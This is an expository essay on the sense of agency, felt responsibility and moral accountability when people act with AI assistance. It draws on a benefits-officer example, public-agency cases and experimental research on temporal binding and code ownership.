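# Sense of agency, felt responsibility and moral accountability when people act with AI assistance

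## Three questions about a person who acts with AI assistance

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Felt responsibility is a person's sense that she should answer for an outcome. A person is morally accountable for an outcome when others can rightly demand that she answer for it, and blame or sanction her if her answer is inadequate, whatever she feels. In daily life the three usually occur together. Someone who throws a ball through a window feels that she broke it, thinks she should answer for it, and can expect the owner to come and ask. When an AI system advises a person, narrows her options or carries out her instructions, some of the three can be present without the others.

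In a hypothetical case, an AI system compares a family's benefits claim with other records and recommends stopping the payment. A benefits officer reads the recommendation and a short reason on her screen, then clicks a button to approve it. The payment stops, and the family loses income it was entitled to. Did the officer experience stopping the payment as her own action? Does she feel responsible for it? Can others, starting with the family, rightly hold her accountable?

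Public agencies already work in roughly this way. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, the journalist Suzanne Blake reports that several US states use AI to look for errors in food-aid cases. Michigan's system, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules and checks cases before staff approve them. It ran 17,500 checks within three months, and state officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). An earlier Michigan system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found no fraud in 93% of them.

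According to Blake, a spokesperson for Michigan's health department said of the newer system that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". This may mean that deciding is the specialist's job, that her decision is what changes the payment, or that she is to blame if the decision is wrong. None of these readings implies that she will feel responsible.

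### Experience, facts and judgements

In *Sense of Agency*, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard (2026) separates the experience of control from the facts of agency, meaning who did what, and from judgements about those facts. In the simplest model, the three agree. A person acts, thereby experiences control over an outcome, and bases a belief about her responsibility on that experience. Haggard needs the distinction because the experience can be wrong in two ways. In a false positive, someone feels that she did something she did not do. In a false negative, she did it but does not feel responsible for the result. If the officer's click stopped the payment but she felt that the computer had stopped it, that is a false negative.

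Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, report evidence that people frequently experience control where they have none. They also report that when people perceive an AI system as more of an agent, their own sense of agency tends to fall even if their objective control stays the same. So a weaker experience of control is poor evidence that the officer had less control.

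Writers divide the experience itself in different ways. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) distinguishes two levels of the sense of agency. The feeling of agency is low-level and is present without the person reflecting on who did what. The judgement of agency is the explicit belief or report that one caused or controlled an outcome. Researchers infer the feeling from distortions in how people perceive time, and they learn the judgement by asking. On this usage, the officer's feeling and judgement can conflict, since she may have had no feeling of stopping anything and still say, when asked, that she stopped the payment. Haggard also speaks of judgements of agency made about other people, such as a court's verdict, which can contradict what the defendant reports.

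The facts of agency also need to be separated. One is who did what, which a log of the officer's clicks may be enough to establish. Another is her causal contribution, or how much difference her action made to the outcome, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the software automatically stops any payment that nobody has ruled on within two days, her approval made the loss happen at most two days sooner than if she had done nothing, though a refusal would have prevented it.

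In real cases, many people contribute to the outcome. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) describes a UK case that involved data matching, with no mention of AI. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit and wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad, so the Home Office matched airline data against HMRC's records. In a pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll data for signs that claimants still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC could not get experienced staff for the full rollout in August 2025, so it used temporary staff and moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it thought the check was too complicated for them. It then opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended each claimant's payments at the start of the enquiry. Some people had flown out of Northern Ireland and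 returned through Ireland and across the land border, and the matching flagged them as possibly non-resident. The audit office estimates that 38% of the cases proved ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or dropped after a payroll check.

Several people played a part in stopping each of those eligible families' money. Somebody at the Home Office ran the match, managers at HMRC moved the check, and a member of staff opened the enquiry. HMRC had appointed no single senior owner for the scheme, and the National Audit Office found that key decisions were made "at an operational level without sufficient scrutiny or challenge". The person who opened the enquiry is the easiest to identify but may have had the least influence on whether the family was on the list.

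### Who has the last word

The officer is the best available witness to her own experience and to whether she feels responsible. Accountability is different because it involves other people. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a paper on managers who work with AI, follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relationship between an actor, who explains, and a forum, which evaluates the explanation. The officer's forum may be her manager, a tribunal or the family. She can give an account without accepting blame. She may be able to show that she could not have known of the error, or that she had no real choice, and either would excuse her from blame.

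The forum can also be wrong. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gave participants a story in which a human set a harmless goal and an AI system pursued it by illegal means, and measured whom they saw as the cause and whom they blamed. The study is explicitly descriptive. Such findings help predict whom the public will blame when a family loses its benefit, but showing that the public is right requires a further, moral argument. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* cites a warning from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish about "moral crumple zones", where the visible operator takes the blame for what others controlled, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. But the paper also assumes that giving a system a cognitive task does not by itself discharge the obligations of a human role, so the officer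 cannot clear herself merely by pointing to the recommendation.

| Notion | What kind of thing it is | Who is the authority on it | How it can be mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | An experience | The officer, as to what she experienced | She experiences control she lacked, or none where she had it |
| Felt responsibility | A self-assessment | The officer, as to what she feels | She feels more or less responsible than her conduct and duties warrant |
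| Moral accountability | A moral standing | Nobody by say-so; it rests on reasons that others can examine | A forum blames someone who lacked control, or excuses someone who neglected a duty |
| Causal contribution | A fact | Whoever has the evidence, including evidence of what would have happened otherwise | The investigation stops at the last person to touch the case |

Two variants of the case show that any one of the three notions in question can be present without the others.

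- The software stopped the payment overnight; in the morning the officer carefully checks a file in which nothing looks wrong, clicks a button that no longer does anything, sees the status change to "stopped", and never hears of the case again.
- The officer sets her queue to approve everything and goes on leave without another thought; a payment stops, and a colleague who had no access to the queue lies awake over the family.

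In the first variant, the officer has the experience of stopping the payment. She does not feel responsible for the loss, because she does not know about it, and nobody can rightly demand that she answer for a stoppage she neither caused nor could have foreseen. In the second, she is accountable, but she has no experience of stopping this payment and does not feel responsible for it. Her colleague feels responsible but has no experience of stopping the payment and is not accountable for it.

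### Four forms of assistance

"Acting with AI assistance" covers arrangements that leave the person with quite different things to do.

In the running case, the system recommends an action and the officer decides whether to follow the recommendation. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to launch an attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The experiment tested whether the "moral behavior" of an AI would affect their decisions and their sense of agency.

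A system can also narrow the options before the person chooses. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the participant's group. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. A benefits office could do the same by greying out "continue payment" on files above a certain risk score. Narrowing can also happen earlier and less visibly. Nevada's food-aid software, in Blake's account, gives potential errors a risk score so that caseworkers can start with the most likely ones. Each caseworker is still free to decide on the file she is reviewing, but the software influences which files she reviews first.

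When a person gives an AI system instructions, the order reverses, so that she speaks first and the system carries out what she asked for. In one condition of the second experiment by Didion and colleagues, participants pressed a left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. In another condition, they pressed only the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. Instructions in an office can also be specific or general. An officer might tell an AI system to suspend everyone whom travel records show abroad for more than twelve weeks. She would never see the family's name, but her causal contribution could be far larger than in the original case, because a single instruction reaches hundreds of households.

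Under joint control, either party may act. Suppose the system can stop a payment by itself, the officer can stop the payment or block the system's stop, and either can move first. Afterwards, she may not know which of them did it, and her failure to step in becomes part of the explanation for what happened. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* covers a study of people paired with an artificial partner. Le, one of the researchers, explained that when the partner can also act, people think about what it might do, which interferes with their own decision whether to act.

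Real systems mix these forms, sometimes within one case. An officer may get a ranked queue, then a recommendation, and then a deadline after which the software proceeds without her.

### Looking back and looking ahead

"Responsible" also has a backward-looking sense, responsibility for what has happened, and a forward-looking sense, a duty to see to what happens next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that in everyday talk, a "moral responsibility" often just means an obligation, whereas philosophers who write about moral responsibility are mostly concerned with praise and blame. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) adds that the backward-looking sense has a descriptive side (who caused the failure) and an evaluative side (who should bear the consequences), and that someone can be responsible for a failure in this sense without being blameworthy.

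Before the officer clicks, she has a forward-looking duty to check the file. If she checks it properly and the error is in data she could not see, she has met that duty, even though the family still loses its income. If she skips the check, she has backward-looking responsibility for the loss because she neglected that duty. Once the mistake is discovered, she has new duties whether or not she was at fault, such as getting the payment restored and reporting what went wrong. Van de Poel and Sand, philosophers of technology, write that the type of control a person needs may depend on the type of responsibility. For example, an officer who could not have detected the error may still be fully able to correct it.

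Felt responsibility can also concern what a person is about to do or what they have already done. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review, takes from the philosopher Hans Jonas a "sense of responsibility" that means thinking critically, before acting, about the purpose and possible consequences of what one does. This sense would lead the officer to open the file before clicking. The guilt she may feel on hearing from the family is a different state, and a person could be prone to one and not the other.

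A human-in-the-loop policy is a law, rule or procedure that requires a person to review, approve or be able to override an AI system's output. Faas and colleagues say the reasons for such oversight include reducing risk by ensuring responsibility, and preserving human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Such a policy can directly create a forward-looking duty. For example, it can require the officer to review every recommendation to stop a payment, starting on Monday. No rule can directly control her experience of stopping a payment or her feelings about it. Whether she is accountable for a particular mistake depends partly on what she could find out and change in the time she had for the file.

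## The sense of agency and how it is measured

When the benefits officer clicks the approve button, the status of the claim changes to "stopped". Psychologists use two processes to explain why she feels that she made this change. Her brain may predict the result before it arrives, or she may infer afterwards that she caused it.

### Prediction and inference

The idea of prediction goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who asked why the world seems to stay still when people move their eyes. The image on the retina moves, but the command to the eye muscles lets the brain predict that motion and cancel it before the person becomes aware of it. The comparator model extends this idea to actions in general. As Haggard describes it, the model has four steps:

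1. The brain sends a motor command to the muscles, such as a command to press a mouse button.
2. At the same time it sends a copy of the command, the efference copy, to an internal model of whatever the person is controlling, which may be a limb or a machine.
3. The internal model predicts the consequences of the command.
4. The brain subtracts the incoming sensory information from the prediction. If nothing is left over, the person experiences the movement and its effect as her own.

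If the officer clicked "approve" and the screen showed "payment continued", the result would not match the prediction. On this model, she would then feel less in control of what happened.

Haggard accepts that prediction matters but sees two difficulties with the model. First, its output is zero exactly when the person is in control. Neuroscientists generally assume that a conscious experience goes with a neural signal, so it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce the experience of having done something. Second, people experience the results of their actions and do not just cancel them. Someone who cooks a soufflé tastes it, and may have cooked it in order to taste it.

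The other difficulty is that people sometimes infer afterwards that they did something, using the same reasoning they would apply to any other event. Suppose the officer clicks, sees nothing change, and an hour later finds that the payment has been stopped. She may conclude that she stopped it, although her motor system did not predict anything that far ahead.

In 2008 Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen proposed a two-step account that includes both processes. In the first step, the brain combines motor signals with what the person sees, hears and feels, and registers an event as self-caused or not. This produces the feeling of agency. In the second step, the person forms a judgement of agency. She can base it on the feeling, but also on her intentions, the situation and who else could have caused the event.

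On this account, an AI recommendation could clearly affect the officer's judgement of agency, because she knows that the software proposed stopping the payment. It is less clear how the recommendation would affect her feeling of agency, because her finger moves as usual and the screen responds as she expects, whoever had the idea.

### Measuring an experience that people barely notice

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people, "Did you do that?" Haggard points out that the question can seem bizarre when nobody else could have done it. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) calls the experience "phenomenologically thin", meaning that people are only minimally aware of it while they act. Researchers have therefore looked for implicit measures, which infer the experience without asking about it. One is sensory attenuation, the tendency to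 perceive the predictable effects of one's own actions as weaker. For example, people tend to hear a tone they trigger as quieter than the same tone triggered by a computer. The most widely used implicit measure is temporal binding, which many authors call intentional binding.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced the measure in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Nine adults watched a clock hand that went round once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms). In the main condition, they pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone sounded 250 ms later. The clock stopped a little later at a random position. Participants then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or, in separate blocks of trials, when they heard the tone.

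People misjudge these times even when the key press has no effect, so the experimenters also ran control trials in which participants pressed the key without a tone, or heard a tone without pressing anything. On average, participants judged a key press on its own to be 6 ms later than it really was, and a key press that caused a tone to be 21 ms later. The difference, 15 ms, is called action binding. They judged a tone on its own to be 15 ms later than it really was, but a tone they had caused to be 31 ms earlier. This shift of 46 ms is called outcome binding. Together the two shifts made the interval between key press and tone seem 61 ms shorter.

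The experimenters then removed the voluntary action. A magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls movement made the participant's hand twitch, and the tone followed 250 ms after the twitch. In another condition, they applied the pulse elsewhere on the head, where it made a click but caused no movement.

| Event before the tone | Shift in the event | Shift in the tone | Change in the perceived interval |
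|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

The twitch and the tone therefore seemed further apart in time. Haggard and colleagues speculated that the mind separates events in time when the person's own action could not plausibly have linked them. They concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for binding intentional actions to their effects.

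These are small averages from noisy judgements. A participant's errors typically varied by 57 to 89 ms from one trial to the next, so each block had 40 trials. The method therefore can't show whether the officer felt agency over one particular click.

The shift also depends on how long the delay before the tone is and whether it is predictable. In a second experiment with twelve students, the tone shifted by 97 ms when it always came 250 ms after the key press, but by only 11 ms when it always came after 650 ms. When the delay varied unpredictably, the shift at 250 ms fell to 32 ms and there was none at the longer delays. Ivanof (2021) found in a doctoral thesis that the clock's speed and radius also significantly affect the amount of binding. A figure of 61 ms from one laboratory and 40 ms from another therefore need not mean that the first group felt more agency.

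The clock has also produced evidence that prediction and inference both contribute. Haggard describes an experiment that he and James Moore published in 2008, in which a key press only sometimes caused a tone. When a tone was likely, participants perceived their key press as later even on trials without a tone, so the shift must have come from a prediction. When a tone was less likely, the shift appeared only on trials with a tone. Since the tone came after the key press, it must have changed the perceived time of the press retrospectively.

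### Estimating an interval

Many studies drop the clock and ask participants to estimate the interval directly. The calculation is simple, but it depends on having a comparison. In an experiment by Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, 26 people wearing virtual-reality headsets pressed a virtual button and heard a tone 200, 400 or 800 ms later. They then typed in how many milliseconds they thought had passed. Their average estimate was 271 ms. When the button went down by itself, their average estimate was 308 ms. Binding is the difference:

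308 ms − 271 ms = 37 ms

The true intervals averaged 467 ms. Participants underestimated them by 196 ms when they pressed the button and by 159 ms when they did nothing, so not all of the 196 ms should be treated as a sign of agency.

In a variant of the method, participants reproduce the interval by holding down a key. Some studies of this kind have found binding at delays of up to four seconds, far longer than those in the original clock experiments. That would make interval methods more suitable for ordinary software, which often takes a second or two to respond. But the clock method measures the shifts in the perceived times of the action and the outcome separately, and *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* suggests that the clock method's results may be more reliable. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study in which the results of the two methods did not correlate.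 Two experiments that both report "binding" may therefore have measured different things.

### Intention or causality?

The name "intentional binding" implies that intention makes an action and its outcome seem closer in time. A rival explanation is that any cause and its effect seem closer, whether or not the cause is intentional. The psychologist Marc Buehner found binding in 2012 when a machine pressed the key, and in 2015 when a machine forced the participant's own key press. In both cases, binding was stronger for intentional actions. Buehner and Gruffydd Humphreys had earlier shown that an intentional action produces no binding if it does not cause the later event. Causality therefore seemed necessary and even sufficient for binding, and intention seemed to strengthen it.

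Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, tested whether intention affects binding when everything else is equal. In one condition, participants in virtual reality pressed a virtual button. In another, they kept still and watched a virtual hand, positioned where their own hand was, press the button while a device on their finger gave them the same touch. In a third, the button went down by itself. A tone followed each time, and participants estimated the interval between the button's movement and the tone. Binding was as strong when they watched the virtual hand as when they pressed the button themselves, and both conditions differed from the one without a hand. In a follow-up experiment, though, people reported more agency when they had really moved. If these results are right, binding can be as strong without an intention as with one, and it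 can stay the same while reported agency changes.

Defenders of the measure reply that researchers should interpret only the difference in binding between a voluntary action and a control that matches it in every other way. Any binding that comes from causality will be in both conditions and will cancel out. Suzuki and colleagues also call for this kind of control. The two sides disagree about whether any binding remains after the subtraction.

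Wiesing and Zimmermann concluded that intention, not causality, produces binding. They tried three times to reproduce the fake-hand result, with 26 people each time, and each time found more binding for real presses. The average interval estimates for real and fake-hand presses were 271 ms and 335 ms in the first experiment, 315 ms and 351 ms in the second, and 378 ms and 410 ms in the third, which followed the original procedure most closely. They could not explain why the original result was different. Their data did not support their suspicion that participants' estimates had drifted towards the average interval and hidden the effect, and they ended by suggesting that the original hand-tracking equipment was too imprecise. Their result does not isolate intention completely, because moving one's hand also produces sensations in the muscles and joints that watching a fake hand does not.

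*No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* addresses that problem by comparing voluntary movements with passive movements of the participant's body and with external events, all about equally predictable, and finds no evidence for "intentional" binding.

The largest body of evidence suggests that volition matters. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, including Haggard, 2025) combined 75 published studies of action binding and outcome binding. Action binding was modest, and stronger for more voluntary actions than for less voluntary controls. Outcome binding was large and also depended on volition, but it varied with the delay, whether the outcome was good or bad, and which sense perceived it. Action binding may therefore be the better indicator of volition, though the effect is smaller.

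This meta-analysis does not settle the dispute. It concerns shifts that researchers measure with a clock, whereas all three experiments on matched controls used interval estimates. Also, if voluntary key presses were more predictable than the involuntary twitches in many of the 75 studies, pooling the results does not correct for that difference. On present evidence, volition probably does increase binding, but the presence of binding is not enough to show that a person experienced agency.

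### Binding and what people report

If binding measures the sense of agency, one might expect people with strong binding to report strong agency. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) tested this with 78 people in Budapest. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 ms, and held down the space bar for as long as they thought the interval had lasted. In other blocks, they judged the interval between two tones played by the computer in the same way. After each block of key presses, they rated on a nine-point scale how confident they felt that their key presses had produced the tones.

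The usual binding effect appeared clearly, but binding correlated only weakly with the ratings (.08 to .17, depending on the delay), and none of these correlations was statistically significant. Even at .17, one measure would account for about 3% of the variation in the other. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the weak correlations, since people who showed strong binding at one delay tended to show it at the others (correlations of .41 to .72). Binding did not correlate significantly with sensory attenuation either.

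The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized correlation but could easily have missed a weak one. Dewey and Knoblich also note that it was obvious who was causing the tones, so participants may have answered more from what they knew than from what they felt. The correlation might be stronger when it is unclear who did what, as it often is when a person works with software.

*Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* later reported a similar pattern using a virtual hand. The same manipulations often changed binding and ratings in the same direction, but no correlation between them was significant. This can happen because a change in the task can raise the average of both measures even if the people who show the most binding are not the ones who give the highest ratings. Binding may therefore be somewhat useful for comparing two versions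 of a task but nearly useless for ranking people by how much agency they experience.

Average results on implicit and explicit measures sometimes differ too. Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, found a dissociation between implicit and explicit agency in a task where actions caused outcomes only some of the time. In a 2011 experiment that Dewey and Knoblich describe, one participant started a movement and carried a second, passive participant along. Both showed binding, but only the one who started the movement reported agency.

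Studies conflict over whether the sense of agency depends on an outcome being good or bad. This matters for an officer whose click ends a family's income. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* found that this affected the implicit measure but not explicit reports. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites work that found more consistent effects on explicit reports than on implicit measures. It also describes the relevance of implicit measures to social ideas of responsibility as unclear.

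One interpretation is that binding reflects the feeling of agency and ratings reflect the judgement, so the two need not agree closely. This fits the two-step account, but it makes the claim about binding hard to test, because any disagreement with what people report then counts as confirmation that there are two levels. A study that finds less binding when people use an AI system has not shown that they would say they were less in control. Researchers who want to know that have to ask them as well, and some have used both measures with a machine taking part.

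### Advice changes the choosing

Even if binding measured the feeling of agency perfectly, it would concern only the link between a key press and what follows. In the 2002 experiment, participants had one key and decided only when to press it. AI advice affects an earlier stage, when a person decides what to do. Suppose the officer stops one payment after working through the file herself and another because the software recommended it. The click and the delay before the status changes are the same in both cases, so her binding could be identical, even though she did far more of the deciding in the first.

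Binding is somewhat sensitive to choice. Haggard cites experiments in which part of the effect depended on choosing between alternative actions, and others in which people showed less binding when someone coerced them. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment in which the sense of agency was strongest when participants had the most options and weakest when they had only one. But coercion and a lack of options take choices away, whereas an officer who receives a recommendation can still click either button.

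Pagliari and colleagues also discuss the idea that people feel more agency over an action when it is easier to select. If this applies to office decisions, a clear recommendation might make the officer hesitate less and so feel that the click is more her own, even though it reduces her part in the decision. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that advice always weakens the feeling of agency.

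Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that researchers should study agency over decisions separately from agency over movements and their effects. Kong distinguishes three levels of experience: originating and committing to a decision, controlling one's movements, and causing an effect. The officer might say "I decided to stop the payment", "I clicked" and "I stopped the payment", and mean the second and third more than the first. Kong argues that deciding is itself a mental action, which a person can experience as her own even if no movement follows. A 2021 experiment that Kong cites provides some support. Participants reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed one of their thoughts had triggered it as when they believed a movement had.

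Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of agency over their decisions without changing measures of agency over outcomes. To test this, researchers would compare choices that people made by themselves with choices they adopted after an AI agent strongly suggested them. Kong reports no data, and the proposed test has some problems:

- The main measure is self-report. A participant who knows that the AI suggested an option may give a lower rating simply because she remembers where the idea came from. That would be a correct judgement about the facts, and it need not mean that deciding felt any different.
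- Self-report will miss influence that people do not notice. If the software decides which facts appear at the top of the file, the officer may sincerely report that the decision was entirely her own. Kong's reason for studying decisions is that AI can shape them in this way.
- Kong also predicts that disturbances at the level of decisions, such as an abrupt change of mind, will carry through to the experience of causing the outcome. Both predictions can hold only if a suggestion disturbs a decision differently from a change of mind, so an experimenter would have to say in advance which result would count against the theory.

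The distinction between deciding and causing is still useful. Asking participants "did you decide this?" as well as "did you cause this?" takes little extra effort, and researchers studying AI advice may miss the effect they are looking for if they ask only about outcomes.

Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, tried to avoid self-report by using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They analysed data from 27 people who played a card game involving risk. In one condition, the experimenters told participants that an AI system was monitoring their brains and playing inaudible sounds to improve their card choices. In the other, they said the system was off. No such system existed, and the experimenters had fixed the order of winning and losing cards. Fourteen participants said afterwards that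 they had fully believed the story, and eleven had minor suspicions.

The EEG signals differed between the conditions in two frequency ranges, alpha and low beta, which earlier studies had linked to agency over movements. Villa and colleagues conclude that merely believing in AI help reduces the sense of agency, but their results do not support such a firm conclusion. In their statistical analysis, power in both ranges was lower when participants believed they had no help, yet they write in the discussion that it decreased with AI assistance. One of the earlier studies they rely on associated a stronger sense of agency with more power in these ranges, which would mean that participants felt more agency when they believed they had AI help. Winning a card also changed alpha power about ten times as much as this belief did, so the signal responds to other things too. Asking the 27 participants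 how far the choices felt like their own would have helped to decide between these interpretations, but the paper reports no such rating.

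## Felt responsibility and what the questionnaires ask

Researchers usually measure felt responsibility by asking people about it, but the question "Do you feel responsible?" is ambiguous. If the benefits officer says yes, she may mean that she controlled the decision, that her click caused the loss, that the decision was her own work, that she is to blame, that she feels guilty, or that it is her job to put things right.

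### Six possible meanings

Control and causation are closest to the judgement of agency. In *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership*, Polimetla, Gero and Glassman developed questions about why people feel that a creative work is theirs. One begins "How much control did you have over the creative decisions" and goes on to mention the final product. Haggard's question about causation is simply "Did you do that?" The officer might answer yes and still report very little control, for example if her manager expects her to approve nearly everything.

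Ownership of the work, which psychologists call psychological ownership, is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) traces the concept to research on behaviour in organisations. Researchers don't agree on how to ask about it. Polimetla and colleagues cite studies of AI-assisted writing with questions such as "to whom should this text belong" and statements such as "I feel like this writing was purely produced by me". The question is about who is entitled to the text, while the statement is about who made it. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, notes that "my code" can likewise mean code that a programmer wrote, inherited, maintains or has to repair. When the officer says "my case", she may mean only that the file is in her queue.

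Questions about blame usually concern somebody else. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, had people rate how blameworthy the characters in short stories were. In a matching experiment on good deeds, they asked, "To what extent should Liang Ke's behaviour be praised?", with answers from 1 to 7. A version for the officer could ask to what extent people should blame her. The word "should" makes this a request for a moral verdict. A question about guilt would instead have to ask how she feels, because guilt is an emotion.

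The last meaning is a felt duty to see that things go right. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) reports a survey of developers who used such a tool at work. It found that 89.2% felt they had a responsibility to keep copyrighted material out of their code, and 96.2% felt the tool had that responsibility. If the same people answered both questions, at least 85% assigned the responsibility to both. Assigning responsibility to the tool therefore does not necessarily reduce the responsibility people feel themselves. A questionnaire that made people divide 100 points between themselves and the tool would not have shown this.

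Suppose the officer checked the family's file with care, approved the recommendation, and later learned that the family was entitled to the money. The error was in data that she could not see. She might answer six questions like this, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely):

| Question | Answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did you control the decision? | 3 | She could have refused, but had little time and only the facts on her screen |
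| Did your action stop the payment? | 7 | It stopped when she clicked |
| Was the decision your own work? | 2 | The software picked the case and wrote the reasons |
| Are you to blame? | 1 | She could not have found the error |
| Do you feel guilty? | 6 | She keeps thinking about the family |
| Is it up to you to put it right? | 7 | The file is hers and she can restart the payment |

Her average is 4.3. A colleague who answered 4 to four of the questions and 5 to the other two would have the same average but a very different state of mind.

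Survey answers also show that people can feel responsible for work they don't consider their own. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) surveyed 33 students who had built applications in pairs with AI coding agents, which plan and write software with little help. While 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, 52% felt responsible for its defects. Of the 17 students who felt responsible, six said they could not modify the code without the agent, so they could not have fixed the defects alone.

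### What felt responsibility adds to agency

Felt responsibility adds a moral evaluation to the judgement of agency. An officer who closes a claim at the claimant's request knows that she closed it, but probably doesn't think she has anything to answer for.

According to Frith (2013), in *Action, agency and responsibility*, people feel responsible when they experience themselves as the cause of an outcome and also think that they could have chosen otherwise. This second thought makes regret possible. Frith distinguishes regret from disappointment, which people feel when a result is merely worse than they expected. In one study Frith cites, people felt much less regret about an action when a group had chosen it by majority, even if they had voted for it themselves. In another, they felt less regret after a habitual choice than after a novel one. An officer who approves recommendations all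 day is acting largely from habit, so she might feel less regret about any one of them. It is less clear whether a software recommendation also reduces regret as a majority vote does, since the software is not a group of colleagues who share the decision.

People can also feel responsible for things they did not do. If the officer leaves a file unopened until the deadline passes and the software stops the payment, she may feel responsible although she never clicked anything. Temporal binding could not be measured in such a case, because she performed no action to time. A team leader may also feel responsible for a trainee's mistake. Felt responsibility can shrink as well. *Only giving orders?*, an experimental study of people who give or receive commands, describes a continual balance between taking responsibility for one's own actions and passing it to those in authority.

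Another difference is that responsibility depends on how bad the outcome is. Li and colleagues gave 623 people six stories each, in one of four versions that varied whether the character intended harm and whether harm followed. Participants blamed characters more when the outcome was worse, but intention mattered more. A rise of one standard deviation in the rated badness of the outcome went with a rise of 0.26 standard deviations in blame, compared with 0.70 for intention. Participants were judging fictional strangers, so the study makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that the officer would judge herself more harshly if the family lost its home than if the money came a day late.

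In *Experience of agency and sense of responsibility*, Moretto, Walsh and Haggard (2011) tested whether an action's consequences influence temporal binding. Participants made simple hand movements and reported when they perceived the movements and their effects. The movements were part of scenarios with moral or merely economic consequences, which participants could not predict. The perceived time of the effect shifted further back towards the action in moral scenarios than in economic ones, and further for severely negative consequences than for moderately negative ones. Since participants could not predict the severity, it probably changed the perceived timing after the consequence was known. Moretto and colleagues suggest that binding may be a low-level marker of the sense of responsibility.

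The suggestion goes well beyond the result. Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues (2012), in *It's Not My Fault*, found weaker binding when an action lost money. Both findings can be right, because Moretto and colleagues compared severe with moderate harm, whereas Takahata and colleagues studied monetary gains and losses. But a worse outcome evidently does not always strengthen binding. To show that binding marks felt responsibility, researchers would also need to find that people with stronger binding report more responsibility. Dewey and Knoblich found hardly any link even between binding and reported agency.

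Some writers nevertheless treat felt responsibility and the sense of agency as the same thing. Spaccasassi (2023) uses "feelings of responsibility" for what binding and ratings of control measure. A reader could easily conclude that participants felt answerable for what happened, when they had only judged times and rated their control.

### Ownership and responsibility when AI does the work

People feel less ownership of work that an AI system helped to produce. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 participants who programmed with ChatGPT and 26 who worked without AI. On average, the ChatGPT group considered 44.6% of the submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% for the group without AI. The groups scored 2.92 and 4.30, respectively, on a psychological ownership scale. Two other experiments from 2026 measured responsibility as well as ownership.

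In *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), developers worked with a coding assistant at three levels of autonomy. The assistant gave minimal help at the low level, made substantial suggestions at the medium level, and wrote the complete code at the high level. Every participant tried all three levels, and Camargo reports that there were 30 participants. In the officer's job, the equivalents might be software that marks a discrepancy in the file, software that drafts most of the decision, and software that produces the finished decision for her to sign.

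The aspects of ownership that Seo and colleagues measured did not change together:

- Possession, the sense that the code was one's own, fell with each increase in autonomy.
- Identity, roughly the sense that the code reflected oneself, was similar at the low and medium levels and fell substantially at the high level.
- Responsibility was lower at the medium and high levels than at the low level, though developers kept some sense of it throughout.

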